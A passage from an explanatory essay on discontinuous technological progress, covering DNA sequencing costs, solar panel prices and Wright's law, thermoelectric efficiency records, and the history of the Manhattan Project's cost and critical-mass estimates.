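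The cost even rose by 12 percent between April and October 2012. Grant's *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows* called this the first increase on record, although the series has a tiny one in 2005. In 2015 the cost fell threefold within a quarter, when the centres' figures began to reflect the HiSeq X Ten, a group of Illumina machines working in parallel. That drop put the cost 6 years ahead of the slow trend since October 2011, or almost 10 years ahead if the trend is measured from April 2012. Measured in years of progress, the biggest single step therefore came in 2015 rather than 2008, mainly because the cost had fallen so little just before it.

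### How much of the break comes from the bookkeeping

NHGRI used only Sanger's method for its cost figures up to October 2007. It switched entirely to the new machines in January 2008, more than two years after 454 started selling them. The January report used costs from 454's machines and the April report used those from Illumina and SOLiD, so the technology behind the centres' figures changed twice in six months.

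Those two reports together show a 5.3-fold fall. Some of that fall probably happened earlier but went unrecorded in the series, much as the pump in the threshold example improved for years before anyone counted it. If the cost had fallen evenly from October 2005 to April 2008, it would have dropped 2.5-fold a year, with no sudden break. This is only an illustration, because the first machines may not have immediately made it cheaper to sequence a whole genome.

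From April 2008 to October 2011, when the series contained only second-generation machines, the cost fell another 175-fold, or 4.4-fold a year. The date of the switch to these machines made the start of the fall look sharper, but the switch cannot explain the faster pace that followed.

The cost per genome is also a calculation, not the bill for an actual genome:

cost per genome = cost per megabase × 3,000 × coverage

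Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain that the assumed coverage rose from 6 to 10 in January 2008 and to 30 in April because short reads need more overlap. The cost per genome therefore understates the improvement. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost per megabase fell 26-fold, five times as much as the cost per genome. Even measured by cost per megabase, neither of the two reports is more than about 4 years ahead of the old trend.

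But the product had also become easier to make. From 2008 the figures assume that a reference genome is available for comparison, and NHGRI says that sequencing a species without one would take more coverage. The $7,743 genome of 2011 was therefore not the same product as the one that cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2000. The centres also did not sequence mainly human DNA until 2009. Before that, the price of a human genome was calculated from what they spent on sequencing chickens, honeybees and sea urchins.

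NHGRI counts labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and the sequencing machines, whose cost it spreads over three years. It leaves out quality control, developing new methods, computing equipment, managing individual projects and nearly all analysis, including assembling the reads and identifying how a person's genome differs from the reference. As sequencing itself became cheap, the omitted costs made up a larger share of the total, so the total cost of a useful result must have fallen by less than the series shows. At some point in the programme period that began in 2004, NHGRI also stopped counting certain development costs, so a little of the later fall may come from the narrower definition.

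### Measured costs and advertised prices

Sequencing costs reached NHGRI's first target almost exactly on time, falling from $108,065 in July 2009 to $70,333 in October. The second target, $1,000, was due in 2014, but the centres were still paying between $4,000 and $5,700 that year. The cost was down to $1,015 in February 2017 and first fell below $1,000 in February 2019.

Illumina had announced a $1,000 genome in January 2014, when it introduced the HiSeq X Ten. Illumina's *The Price is Right* claims that the price fell 200-fold from the start of 2009 to the end of 2014, including sample preparation, instrument wear and labour. In NHGRI's series, the fall over the same six years was about 60-fold. Both figures could be right, because a manufacturer can quote what its newest machine achieves at full capacity, while the centres that supplied NHGRI's data were still using older equipment and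 included other expenses. In this case, the measured cost took three years to catch up with Illumina's announcement.

NHGRI's series ended in May 2022, and since then the only new figures have been prices announced by companies. Illumina said later that year that its next machine could bring the price of a genome down to $200, and a newer firm, Ultima Genomics, had already promised $100. Complete Genomics' *The Race to Affordable Next-Generation Sequencing Costs* (2024) advertises a genome for less than $100. Such prices often cover little more than the chemicals, so they aren't directly comparable with NHGRI's figures. Taken at face value, the Complete Genomics price would mean that costs had halved every year since the series ended, considerably faster than in the decade before. Roche, which had bought 454 and later given it up, presented another new sequencing method in 2025.

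A successor to the official series is unlikely. Wetterstrand and LoTempio argue that there are now too many suppliers and too many kinds of genome for one curve to cover. Illumina's short reads are cheap and accurate but need a reference genome. Machines from Pacific Biosciences and Oxford Nanopore produce much longer reads, which cost more but let a laboratory assemble a genome from scratch. Many projects combine short and long reads.

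### How much the public programmes caused

The reference genome is the strongest evidence that public money mattered. Reads of 35 bases are of little use for a human genome without a reference to compare them with, and the public project had made its sequence freely available by the time the new machines arrived. Celera had also produced a sequence, so a private reference was possible, but a company could have charged for access. Schloss notes that the large centres were also among the first to adopt new machines and told the manufacturers what was wrong with them.

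Schloss also credits the 2004 programme with helping to fund versions of nearly every sequencing technology now on sale. He ran the programme, so he is well placed to know but is not a neutral judge. Even if he is right, the technologies might have existed without the programme's funding.

That programme probably did not play a large role in the break of 2008, because work on the new machines began before its first grants. Solexa's founders, who were at Cambridge in England, started the company in 1998, six years before those grants. Researchers had published the method behind the 454 machine in 1996, and 454 was selling machines only about a year after the programme began. Schloss, Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge in *Cultivating DNA Sequencing Technology After the Human Genome Project* (2020) that when the Human Genome Project ended in 2003, companies were already working on several alternatives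 to Sanger's method, most of them based on older ideas. The grants may have sped up this work.

Long reads have a clearer connection to public grants. From 1995, NHGRI funded early research on nanopores, tiny holes used to identify the bases in a DNA strand as it passes through. Oxford Nanopore received no money directly from NHGRI, but it licensed the work of many researchers who had. Pacific Biosciences, which grew out of a Cornell University group, received a small-business grant and later money from the 2004 programme. The two companies' machines contributed almost nothing to the fall in NHGRI's cost series, which tracks cheap short reads. Their main achievement was to make gapless genomes possible.

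Competition is the other likely cause. Costs fell fastest while half a dozen companies were competing for the market, and the rapid fall ended as most of them dropped out. It is hard to tell which came first, because firms may also have left when the easy gains ran out. The centres' cumulative output rose about 870-fold in those four years, so part of the fall would have come from the learning curve, the tendency of costs to drop as total output grows. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand attribute most of the fall to the machines and some to savings the centres found themselves.

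NHGRI's budget for its sequencing centres peaked in 2002 and was only 55 to 62 percent of that peak between 2008 and 2011, so the break was not caused by a surge in public spending on sequencing at the time. If public money did bring cheap sequencing forward, it was probably mostly the money spent in the 1990s and early 2000s, which produced steady progress at the time and left behind a reference genome and a market for faster machines.

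## Solar cells and thermoelectric generators

Solar cells make electricity from sunlight, and thermoelectric generators make it from differences in temperature. Both use energy that would otherwise go to waste, are made of semiconductors, and have no moving parts. Engineers had practical versions of both by the end of the 1950s. Since 1975, solar panels have become more than 400 times cheaper. Thermoelectric generators have improved much less and are still used mainly where nobody can repair or refuel an engine, such as on spacecraft.

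### How a solar cell works

Most solar cells are thin slices of silicon, called wafers. An electron in silicon stays with its atom unless it gains a minimum amount of energy, called the *bandgap*, of about 1.1 electronvolts. Light arrives in packets called photons, and a photon with at least that much energy can free one electron. Manufacturers add different impurities to the two sides of the wafer, which creates an electric field between them. The field drives the freed electrons to one side. They can return only through an external wire, and they do useful work on the way.

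A solar cell's efficiency is the share of the light's energy that it converts to electricity. An ordinary silicon cell unavoidably loses much of that energy. Photons below 1.1 electronvolts pass through it. A photon of 2.2 electronvolts still frees only one electron, and about half of its energy turns into heat. The website Live in the Future (2026) gives the theoretical limit for an ordinary silicon cell as 29.4 percent.

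A solar panel, or module, is a set of connected cells under glass. Its rating in watts is its output in strong sunlight under standard conditions, so the price per watt falls when panels get cheaper to make or more efficient.

### Fifty years of prices

The table takes prices, in 2021 dollars, and the world's total installed capacity from Gapminder's *Solar panel price trend* (2023).

| Year | Price per watt | Cumulative capacity (megawatts) |
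|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $115.28 | 0.5 |
| 1980 | $31.88 | 8 |
| 1990 | $10.53 | 212 |
| 2000 | $5.66 | 1,103 |
| 2004 | $4.11 | 3,050 |
| 2007 | $4.56 | 8,503 |
| 2009 | $2.78 | 22,836 |
| 2012 | $0.95 | 101,645 |
| 2015 | $0.63 | 224,070 |
| 2021 | $0.27 | 855,162 |

The solar module price fell 432-fold in 46 years, or about 12 percent a year. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) combines three sources, switching between them in 2004 and 2010, and excludes installation costs.

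Panels have become cheaper still since 2021. PV Tech's *Solar PV LCOE ticks marginally upwards in 2025, reaching US$44/MWh* (2026) reports that prices fell sharply between 2022 and 2025, then held steady into early 2026. In mid-November 2026, Chinese exporters were charging about $0.106 a watt, according to pv magazine's *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip as makers clear low-efficiency stock* (2026). That figure is in current dollars and excludes shipping, so it isn't quite comparable with those in the table. It may also exaggerate how much manufacturing costs have fallen, because China's manufacturers had built up so much capacity that their trade association announced plans to cut production.

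### Wright's law

In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a fixed share each time the number built so far doubled. Economists have since applied *Wright's law* to the cost of many products:

cost now = earlier cost × (cumulative output now ÷ earlier cumulative output)^(−b)

Each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), which is 20 percent if the exponent b is 0.32. If panels cost $1.00 a watt when the world has made 100 gigawatts of them, they should cost $0.80 at 200 gigawatts, $0.64 at 400 and $0.51 at 800. The formula doesn't include time, so the yearly fall in cost depends on how fast cumulative output grows. If output doubles every two years, the cost falls by about 11 percent a year, and if it doubles only every ten years, by about 2 percent.

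Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%* gives the usual estimate, that prices fall by about 20 percent per doubling. The first and last rows of the table give a rate of about 25 percent. After twenty doublings, the price would be almost four times as high at the 20 percent rate as at the 25 percent rate.

The law may also explain why solar prices fell so fast when the industry was tiny. Going from half a megawatt of panels to 212 megawatts took nearly nine doublings and made panels eleven times cheaper, yet all 212 megawatts would supply less power than one medium-sized power station. The same number of doublings from 2021 would take about 340 million megawatts, far more than anyone expects to install soon.

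A good fit to Wright's law doesn't prove that making more panels made them cheaper. Output and research both grew over the same decades, and cheaper panels also attracted more buyers. When output grows exponentially, a steady fall in cost with time looks almost the same as a steady fall with output, and statistical tests across many technologies can only partly distinguish the two.

### The silicon shortage and the drop that followed

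For decades, solar manufacturers relied on silicon left over from the computer chip industry, which bought more than 80 percent of the world's pure silicon before 2000 and rejected wafers that were good enough for solar panels. In 2004 Germany greatly increased its subsidies for solar power, and demand outgrew this supply. Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon market analysis* reports that before the boom, silicon producers wanted firm commitments from solar companies before building new plants, having lost money on earlier expansions for the chip industry. The solar companies saw low prices on the open market and did not want to pay in advance.

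The price of silicon rose from $25 a kilogram in 2003 to as much as $250 in 2008, according to The Economist's *Silicon rally* (2008). Spot prices, paid for immediate delivery, went even higher. MIT Technology Review (2008) gives $400 for 2007, while Greentech Media's *Polysilicon prices head for a steep fall* gives $200 for 2007 and a peak of $500 in 2008. Most manufacturers had long-term contracts and paid less. For a panel with the typical silicon content of 2001, a rise from $25 to $250 would have added about $3.50 a watt, but the average panel price rose by only 45 cents a watt between 2004 and 2007.

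New silicon plants then opened, and the spot price fell to $125 by March 2009 and $28 by March 2012, as Sun & Wind Energy (2012) reported. Panels became a third cheaper in 2009 alone. (The drop was smaller in the United States, where EIA's *Solar shipments up, prices down* (2011) puts it at 20 percent.)

The 2009 drop in solar panel prices, which looks sudden on a graph of yearly prices, brought the price back to about where it would have been without the silicon shortage. Between 1980 and 2004 the price fell by 8.2 percent a year. At that rate a panel would have cost $2.68 in 2009, and it actually cost $2.78. Engineers had continued to reduce the amount of silicon they used during the shortage, but the high price of silicon kept the savings from showing in panel prices.

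After the shortage, the price fell below the old trend and kept falling. The largest drop, 46 percent in 2012, equalled about 7 years of progress at the 1980–2004 pace, less than the 10 years that AI Impacts requires for a jump. (The figures for that period seem to follow thin-film panels, a less common type, so the exact size of the drop is doubtful.) Prices were 11 years ahead of the old trend by 2013 and 15 years ahead by 2021. Progress in solar power therefore sped up, as it did in DNA sequencing, but less sharply and for longer. From 2004 to 2021, including the shortage, the price fell by an average of 15 percent a year.

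Faster growth in output explains only part of the faster fall in prices after 2004. Total capacity grew by 28 percent a year before 2004 and by 39 percent a year afterwards. Under Wright's law, if prices had kept falling by 21 percent per doubling of capacity, they would have fallen by about 11 percent a year after 2004. They actually fell by 15 percent a year, or about 29 percent per doubling.

### How forecasters missed it

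Many official projections of solar growth were less accurate than extending the past trend would have been. Year after year, the main scenarios of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, showed annual solar installations levelling off near their size at the time. In Gapminder's figures, annual installations grew from 17 gigawatts in 2010 to 48 in 2015 and 128 in 2020. The IEA points out that its scenarios show the consequences of given policies and are not forecasts, but governments and companies have often read them as forecasts.

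Projections of cost had the same fault. Rupert Way and colleagues at the University of Oxford collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projection was 2.6 percent a year, and none was above 6 percent. Costs actually fell by about 15 percent a year. *The impact of policy on technology innovation and cost reduction*, a working paper from Imperial College London, also says that the fall in panel costs defied expectations.

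Extending simple trends would have come closer, but would still have overestimated the price. The price trend of 1980–2004, extended to 2021, would have given $0.96 a watt. Wright's law, with the correct figure for future output, would have given $0.59, more than double the actual $0.27. Nobody in 2004 knew that figure, so a forecast from Wright's law would also have required a forecast of how many panels people would buy.

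The shortage probably made the trend harder to trust. A forecaster in 2008 saw four years without progress and could reasonably have concluded that silicon panels had reached their limit. The IEA has since forecast 3,600 gigawatts of new solar power for 2026 to 2031, or about 600 gigawatts a year. IRENA's *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 500 gigawatts were added in 2025. Growth that slow would be a sharp break with the past, but it is less implausible than it was in 2010 because the market is now so large.

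### What made panels cheaper

Wright's law treats a solar factory as a box with money going in and panels coming out. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, opened the box. They wrote the cost of a silicon panel as

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + costs that depend on factory size) ÷ (watts per panel × yield)

where the costs are per panel and yield is the share of production that is good enough to sell. They filled in the equation for 1980, 2001 and 2012, when the cost was $29.07, $4.08 and $1.08 in 2015 dollars. These are manufacturers' costs, so they don't include the profits that come and go with shortages.

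It is hard to divide the credit because the savings overlap. Once silicon is cheap, for instance, using less of it saves little. Kavlak and colleagues deal with this by multiplying the logarithm of each change by an average of the costs it affected over the period. Efficiency rose from 8 to 13 percent between 1980 and 2001, a factor of 1.6 whose natural logarithm is 0.49. Efficiency affects every cost, and the average total cost was about $12.30 a watt, so it gets credit for about $6 of the $25 fall.

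| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper materials other than silicon | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Cheaper silicon | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon per wafer area | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger factories | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

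Each cause accounts for less than a quarter of the total fall in panel costs, and Kavlak and colleagues suggest that this may be why the decline was fairly steady. Their explanation fits the argument that progress towards a goal with many parts is steadier because gains in the different parts average out. A typical factory made 1 megawatt of panels a year in 1980, 13 in 2001 and 1,000 in 2012, so factory size also became the main source of savings as efficiency's contribution shrank.

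Kavlak and colleagues also grouped the causes by type of activity. They attribute 59 percent of the fall to research and development, 22 percent to economies of scale and only 7 percent to *learning by doing*, the small improvements from repeating routine work. The 7 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the common reading of Wright's law, in which practice itself makes production cheaper. Higher output seems to have lowered costs more by paying for big factories and research than through practice.

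The study attributes about 60 percent of the fall to government policies that created customers, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity. This estimate depends on the assumption that private companies, drawn in by those customers, did half of the research. If private research had achieved nothing, which the paper considers unlikely, the share would be about a third. As much as 23 percent of the fall may have come from outside the solar industry, mostly from chipmakers who had already learned to purify and slice silicon. Dividing the fall among causes involves judgement, and the study stops in 2012, before the price fell by another factor of 3.6. Still, the results suggest that the German subsidies did more than add slightly to progress that would have happened anyway.

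### Efficiency, perovskites and tandem cells

Efficiency has improved much less than price. Bell Labs made a silicon cell with 6 percent efficiency in 1954. The record was 26.81 percent in November 2022, according to pv magazine's *Solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2022), and the Chinese manufacturer LONGi raised it to 28.13 percent in 2026. Efficiency has therefore risen less than fivefold in over seventy years, and it is now close to the limit of 29.4 percent.

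Perovskite cells improved much faster. Perovskites are crystals with the same structure as the mineral perovskite, and manufacturers can deposit them as very thin films. According to Live in the Future, Tsutomu Miyasaka's group in Yokohama made the first perovskite solar cell in 2009, with an efficiency of 3.8 percent. The record was 17.9 percent within five years and above 25 percent by 2019. pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2023) lists a record of 26.0 percent, which rose to 28.0 percent three years later. Perovskite cells improved as much in 17 years as silicon cells did in seven decades, though perovskite researchers could build on what others had learned from silicon.

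This catch-up caused no jump in the efficiency record for solar cells as a whole, because perovskites started far behind silicon and rose only to slightly below its level. Perovskite progress has slowed, from almost three percentage points a year at first to less than half a point a year since 2019.

The record perovskite cell is tiny as well. The table gives certified results from pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026).

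| Type | Best cell | Cell area | Large panel | Panel area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon | 28.1% | 140 cm² | 26.4% | 1.9 m² |
| Perovskite | 28.0% | 0.05 cm² | 19.3% | 0.72 m² |
| Perovskite on silicon | 35.2% | 1 cm² | 29.4% | 1.7 m² |

The last row is a *tandem cell*, which gets around the limit for silicon by stacking two materials. The perovskite on top absorbs the high-energy photons and turns them into electricity at a higher voltage than silicon could. The silicon below absorbs the lower-energy photons that pass through. LONGi has since raised the record from 33.9 percent in November 2023 to 35.5 percent, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell* (2026). JinkoSolar has reached 35.24 percent, according to pv magazine's *JinkoSolar claims 35.24% efficiency for perovskite-silicon tandem solar cell* (2026). Cells with a third layer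 are not yet as efficient. Optics & Photonics News' *Record-Breaking Triple-Junction Solar Cells* reports 30.02 percent for a cell with two perovskite layers on silicon, up from 13 percent in 2018.

Durability is the main obstacle to selling perovskites. Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026) describes a tandem cell of perovskite and an organic material that reached 28.04 percent efficiency and kept 90 percent of its initial efficiency after 625 hours of continuous light. The researchers regard that as remarkable stability, but 625 hours is 26 days, and buyers expect silicon panels to last 25 years. Lifetime is a threshold, as it is for a pump that seizes up within minutes, because efficiency matters little if the panel soon fails. If someone solves this problem, cheap tandem panels might enter the market quite suddenly, although anyone following the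 laboratory records would have expected their efficiency.

### Thermoelectric generators and ZT

When one end of a conductor is hotter than the other, its mobile charges drift towards the cold end and build up a voltage. Thomas Seebeck discovered this effect in 1821. The voltage per degree of temperature difference is called the Seebeck coefficient, S. A thermoelectric generator has many small conductors, called legs, between a hot plate and a cold plate, wired so that their voltages add up.

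A good thermoelectric material needs a high voltage and a high electrical conductivity, σ, so that current flows easily. It also needs a low thermal conductivity, κ, because heat that simply leaks through produces nothing. The *figure of merit*, ZT, combines all three with the absolute temperature T:

ZT = S² × σ × T ÷ κ

ZT has no upper limit in theory, but improving one of the quantities in it tends to worsen another. Adding impurities to a semiconductor gives it more mobile charges, which raises σ but lowers S. The charges also carry heat, so κ rises with σ. In a metal, they contribute about L × σ × T to κ, where L is nearly the same for all metals. If nothing else carried heat, ZT would be S² ÷ L, and a ZT of 1 would require an S of about 156 microvolts per degree. Copper's S is about 2, which gives a ZT of roughly 0.0002. A good semiconductor with an S of 200 could reach about 1.6, but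 the vibrations of its atoms also carry heat. If they carry as much as the charges do, ZT drops to 0.8.

ZT determines what share of the heat an ideal generator can convert into electricity. The next table assumes a hot side at 327 °C and a cold side at 27 °C. No engine operating between those temperatures could convert more than 50 percent of the heat.

| ZT | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.5% |
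| 1 | 10.8% |
| 2 | 16.4% |
| 3 | 20.0% |

### Disputed records

In the 1950s, Abram Ioffe in the Soviet Union and others worked out that heavily doped semiconductors were the best candidates. Bismuth telluride soon brought ZT close to 1, where it stayed for more than thirty years. Research continued on a small scale, mostly for spacecraft and for small coolers, which use the same effect in reverse.

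The field revived in 1993, when Lyndon Hicks and Mildred Dresselhaus at MIT calculated that extremely thin layers of bismuth telluride could have a much higher ZT. American military agencies paid for experiments. Most of the later gains came from a simpler idea, *nanostructuring*, which fills a material with boundaries a few billionths of a metre apart. The boundaries scatter the vibrations that carry heat more than they scatter the charges, so κ falls more than σ does. Heat conduction by vibrations is the only contributor to ZT that researchers can reduce without directly worsening the others.

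Later work has not confirmed the most impressive early results. In 2001 Rama Venkatasubramanian's group in North Carolina reported a ZT of 2.4 at room temperature in a film of alternating thin layers, and no other laboratory is known to have reproduced it. A year later a group at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported 1.6 in films of lead compounds containing tiny dots. Researchers from the same laboratory and the University of Illinois later measured such films more directly and found a higher thermal conductivity than the original work had assumed, which means a lower ZT. More modest claims for solid blocks of material have been better supported. In 2008 a team from Boston College and MIT crushed a bismuth telluride alloy into fine powder, pressed it together again and measured a ZT of 1.4. Other groups have obtained similar improvements.

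Tin selenide caused the longest argument. In 2014 a group at Northwestern University reported a ZT of 2.6 at 650 °C in single crystals, without any deliberate nanostructuring. The value was high because the crystals' thermal conductivity was extraordinarily low. Critics pointed out that the crystals seemed less dense than solid tin selenide should be, possibly because they contained gaps, and other laboratories measured higher thermal conductivities. The group defended its measurements. In 2021 members of the same collaboration reported 3.1 at 510 °C in tin selenide made of many small grains. They had removed traces of tin oxide, which conducts heat well and which they argued had raised the thermal conductivity of earlier samples. Several teams have now found values above 2 in related samples, so tin selenide is almost certainly an unusually good material, but there is much less independent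 evidence for the value of 3.1.

Such arguments are hard to settle because ZT combines several measurements. If S is 5 percent too high, σ is 5 percent too high and κ is 10 percent too low, the calculated ZT is 29 percent too high. Tin selenide conducts differently in different directions, so measuring along the wrong one adds another error. Thin films are even harder to measure accurately, because the material underneath can contribute to the reading. In 2019 a Vienna group reported a ZT of 5 to 6 for a metal film on silicon, and some of its members later warned about this effect.

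### From materials to devices

A record ZT applies to one material at its best temperature. A generator's legs are hot at one end and cool at the other, so its efficiency depends on the average ZT over the whole range, which was about 2 for the 2021 tin selenide. A generator also needs two compatible materials, one with negative and one with positive charge carriers, and the weaker one lowers the efficiency of the pair. Some of the output is lost in the electrical contacts. The materials must also survive years of heating and cooling, but tin selenide crystals split easily.

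Commercial thermoelectric generators typically convert around 5 percent of the heat into electricity. In 2017 researchers at the Shanghai Institute of Ceramics built one that converted 12 percent, using different materials for the hot and cold parts of each leg and a temperature difference of 541 °C. By the formula behind the table, a perfect device with a ZT of about 0.75 would have been equally efficient. In practice, then, devices have stayed below a ZT of 1, decades after the first materials reached it. By contrast, LONGi's large silicon panels are 94 percent as efficient as its best cells.

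### Effort, market or physics

Part of the contrast comes from comparing different metrics. Solar efficiency also rose slowly, and the 432-fold gain is in price. Solar prices should be compared with the prices of thermoelectric generators, but no similarly long price series exists for them. Still, solar panels could become cheap with less than a fivefold gain in efficiency because so many other costs could fall. Cheap production helps less with a thermoelectric generator that converts 5 percent of its heat into electricity, since the generator still needs large metal surfaces to bring heat in and carry it away.

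At $0.106 a watt, the more than 500 gigawatts of solar panels added in 2025 would have been worth over $50 billion, and thermoelectric devices earn a tiny fraction of that. But solar panels started with a tiny market too, and their price fell by a factor of eleven before the world had installed 212 megawatts. Thermoelectric generators also had early customers who would pay almost any price, including space agencies and the owners of remote pipelines. But the generators lacked a larger group of customers for whom a somewhat cheaper product would have been good enough. Big power stations already use steam turbines, which convert more than a third of the heat into electricity.

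For most of their history, perovskite solar cells had almost no customers, yet research alone raised their efficiency from 3.8 to 28 percent. A field can evidently make large gains without customers if the physics allows them, but this doesn't show that it can make its products cheap and durable that way. Live in the Future estimates that the output of Oxford PV, one of the few companies making perovskite panels, is 0.02 percent of the world's capacity for making silicon ones.

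Physics is probably the main explanation. When the surroundings are at 25 °C, the laws of thermodynamics allow at most 20 percent of waste heat at 100 °C to be converted to electricity. A ZT of 1 achieves less than 4 percent, and even a reliable ZT of 3 would give only about 7 percent. More effort could bring thermoelectrics closer to those limits, and a subsidised market like Germany's would surely have made the devices cheaper, but a kilowatt of low-temperature heat would still have been worth less than a kilowatt of sunlight.

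## The fission bomb

The fission bomb is the best-known case of a large effort that ended in a jump. A neutron can split the nucleus of a uranium atom, a process called fission, which releases energy and more neutrons. If enough of those neutrons split other nuclei, they start a *chain reaction* that grows exponentially. The United States exploded the first fission bomb on 16 July 1945, less than seven years after the discovery of fission, and did nearly all of the work in the last three of those years.

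### Estimating the critical mass

Physicists had been splitting uranium nuclei since 1934 without knowing it. They thought they were making heavier elements, until Otto Hahn in Berlin identified the fragments in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in Britain, had thought of a chain reaction in 1933. According to AI Impacts, he patented it, had the British authorities keep the patent secret, and by 1934 expected it to be useful for explosives. Once fission was known, the chain reaction was an easy idea to have. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) reports in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that three other physicists thought of it within about a week of the news.

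A chain reaction dies out if too many neutrons escape through the surface, so a bomb needs a minimum amount of material, the *critical mass*. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that suits a bomb. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier but chemically identical, so separating the two takes a huge amount of work. The cost of a bomb therefore depended on the critical mass multiplied by the cost of separating each kilogram, and in 1939 nobody knew either number.

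The table shows how estimates of critical mass changed. The figures come from Ord and from Chadwick (2021), *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, a history by a Los Alamos physicist.

| Date | Who made the estimate | Kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| May 1939 | Francis Perrin, Paris | 44,000 |
| Early 1940 | Frisch and Peierls, Birmingham | 0.6 |
| Summer 1941 | MAUD committee, Britain | 9 (likely) to 43 (pessimistic) |
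| November 1941 | US National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 100 |
| February 1942 | Breit and Oppenheimer | 5 |
| April 1943 | Oppenheimer, Los Alamos | 60 |
| Later in 1943 | Bethe, Los Alamos | 83 |
| Today | | 46 |

The first two estimates of the critical mass differ by a factor of more than 70,000. They don't describe quite the same thing, because Perrin published his before Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls became the first to consider a bomb of nearly pure uranium-235. Britain classed both refugees as enemy aliens but left them free to work on nuclear physics, which seemed less sensitive than radar. They assumed that uranium-235 splits about eight times as readily as it does. Mass grows with the cube of the radius, which magnifies this kind of error, and their estimate was 77 times too small.

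In *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, Frisch and Peierls told the British government that a uranium-235 bomb would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and probably devastate the centre of a big city. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, writes that this was the first technical description of a nuclear weapon to reach senior officials in either Britain or America. The government set up the MAUD committee in response. Frisch and Peierls's underestimate of the critical mass probably helped persuade officials, since nobody had yet separated uranium-235 in visible amounts and a requirement of 46 kilograms would have been easier to dismiss than one of 600 grams.

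The MAUD committee's report of July 1941 gave a sensible range for the critical mass but badly underestimated the cost. It priced a plant for ten bombs a year at $20 million, and the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times as much. The actual operating cost per bomb was about 70 times its estimate of $1.4 million. A bomb took five or six times as much uranium-235 as the committee had assumed, and each kilogram cost more than ten times as much to separate. Even after two years of study by good physicists, the difficulty was uncertain by far more than a factor of ten.

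The physicists were much more confident that a bomb was possible. In October 1941 James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron, told two American visitors that with pure uranium-235 there was a 99 percent chance of an explosion.

### Several routes at once

The American government had set up a Uranium Committee in October 1939, but gave it little money. Its head, Lyman Briggs, filed the MAUD report away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He and the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence then urged officials in Washington to pursue the bomb. The army took charge in August 1942, and General Leslie Groves became head of the Manhattan Project the following month. Robert Oppenheimer directed its laboratory at Los Alamos.

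The bomb's developers pursued two materials, uranium-235 and plutonium. With uranium-235, the bomb itself looked fairly easy to make. Plutonium, a newly discovered element, forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Chemists can separate it from uranium because it is a different element, but in 1942 they had purified only about two millionths of a gram and could only guess at most of its properties.

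The project pursued competing methods of producing each material. For uranium-235 it tried gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation, centrifuges and later thermal diffusion. For plutonium it built reactors that used graphite to slow the neutrons, and paid for heavy water plants in case graphite proved unsuitable. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives the costs to the end of 1945. The gaseous diffusion plant cost $512 million, the electromagnetic plant $478 million, the Hanford plutonium works $390 million and the heavy water plants $27 million. Los Alamos cost $74 million, or 4 percent of the total.

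Trying several routes is expensive, but it makes it more likely that at least one will work. If four independent routes each had a 40 percent chance, the chance of at least one success would be 87 percent. The real routes were less independent, because a critical mass that was too large would have hurt them all. Some also worked better together. Thermal diffusion could never have produced bomb material alone, but late in the war the engineers found it efficient as a first stage for the other plants.

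The project still missed the best method of separation because it gave up on centrifuges. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got centrifuges to work about 50 times as efficiently as the alternatives. Ord blames the wartime teams for settling too soon on one basic design, which parallel funding does not prevent.

In 1944 the plutonium route nearly failed. Plutonium from a reactor contains a little plutonium-240, which is practically impossible to remove and gives off neutrons by itself. These neutrons could start the chain reaction too early and make the bomb fizzle. Los Alamos had planned to use the same simple type of bomb for both uranium and plutonium, but had to abandon it for plutonium and develop a much more difficult type, which a few of its scientists had already been considering.

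By this time the main construction at Hanford was past its peak. Ord suspects that if the physicists had foreseen the problem earlier, they might have dropped plutonium altogether, although it ended up producing more bombs than uranium-235 at about a third of the cost. If so, their failure to foresee it kept a good project going, as the mistaken figure of 600 grams had done.

The uranium route was a backup in case plutonium failed, but it would have produced bombs slowly. *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories* (2025) estimates that uranium alone would not have sufficed for a second bomb until mid-September 1945, with about two months between bombs after that. Both routes succeeded. The first test used plutonium, and in August the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and, three days later, a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. Ord considers the small gap between the two routes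 partly the result of accurate timetabling, since Groves could put more money into whichever route was falling behind.

### Spending and staff

The official historians Hewlett and Anderson published the project's monthly spending. Stan Norris, a biographer of Groves, posted their figures in reply to Wellerstein (2013), *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* The yearly totals are not adjusted for inflation.

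| Period | Spending | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| To end of 1942 | $16 million | $16 million |
| 1943 | $345 million | $361 million |
| 1944 | $939 million | $1,300 million |
| January to August 1945 | $454 million | $1,755 million |

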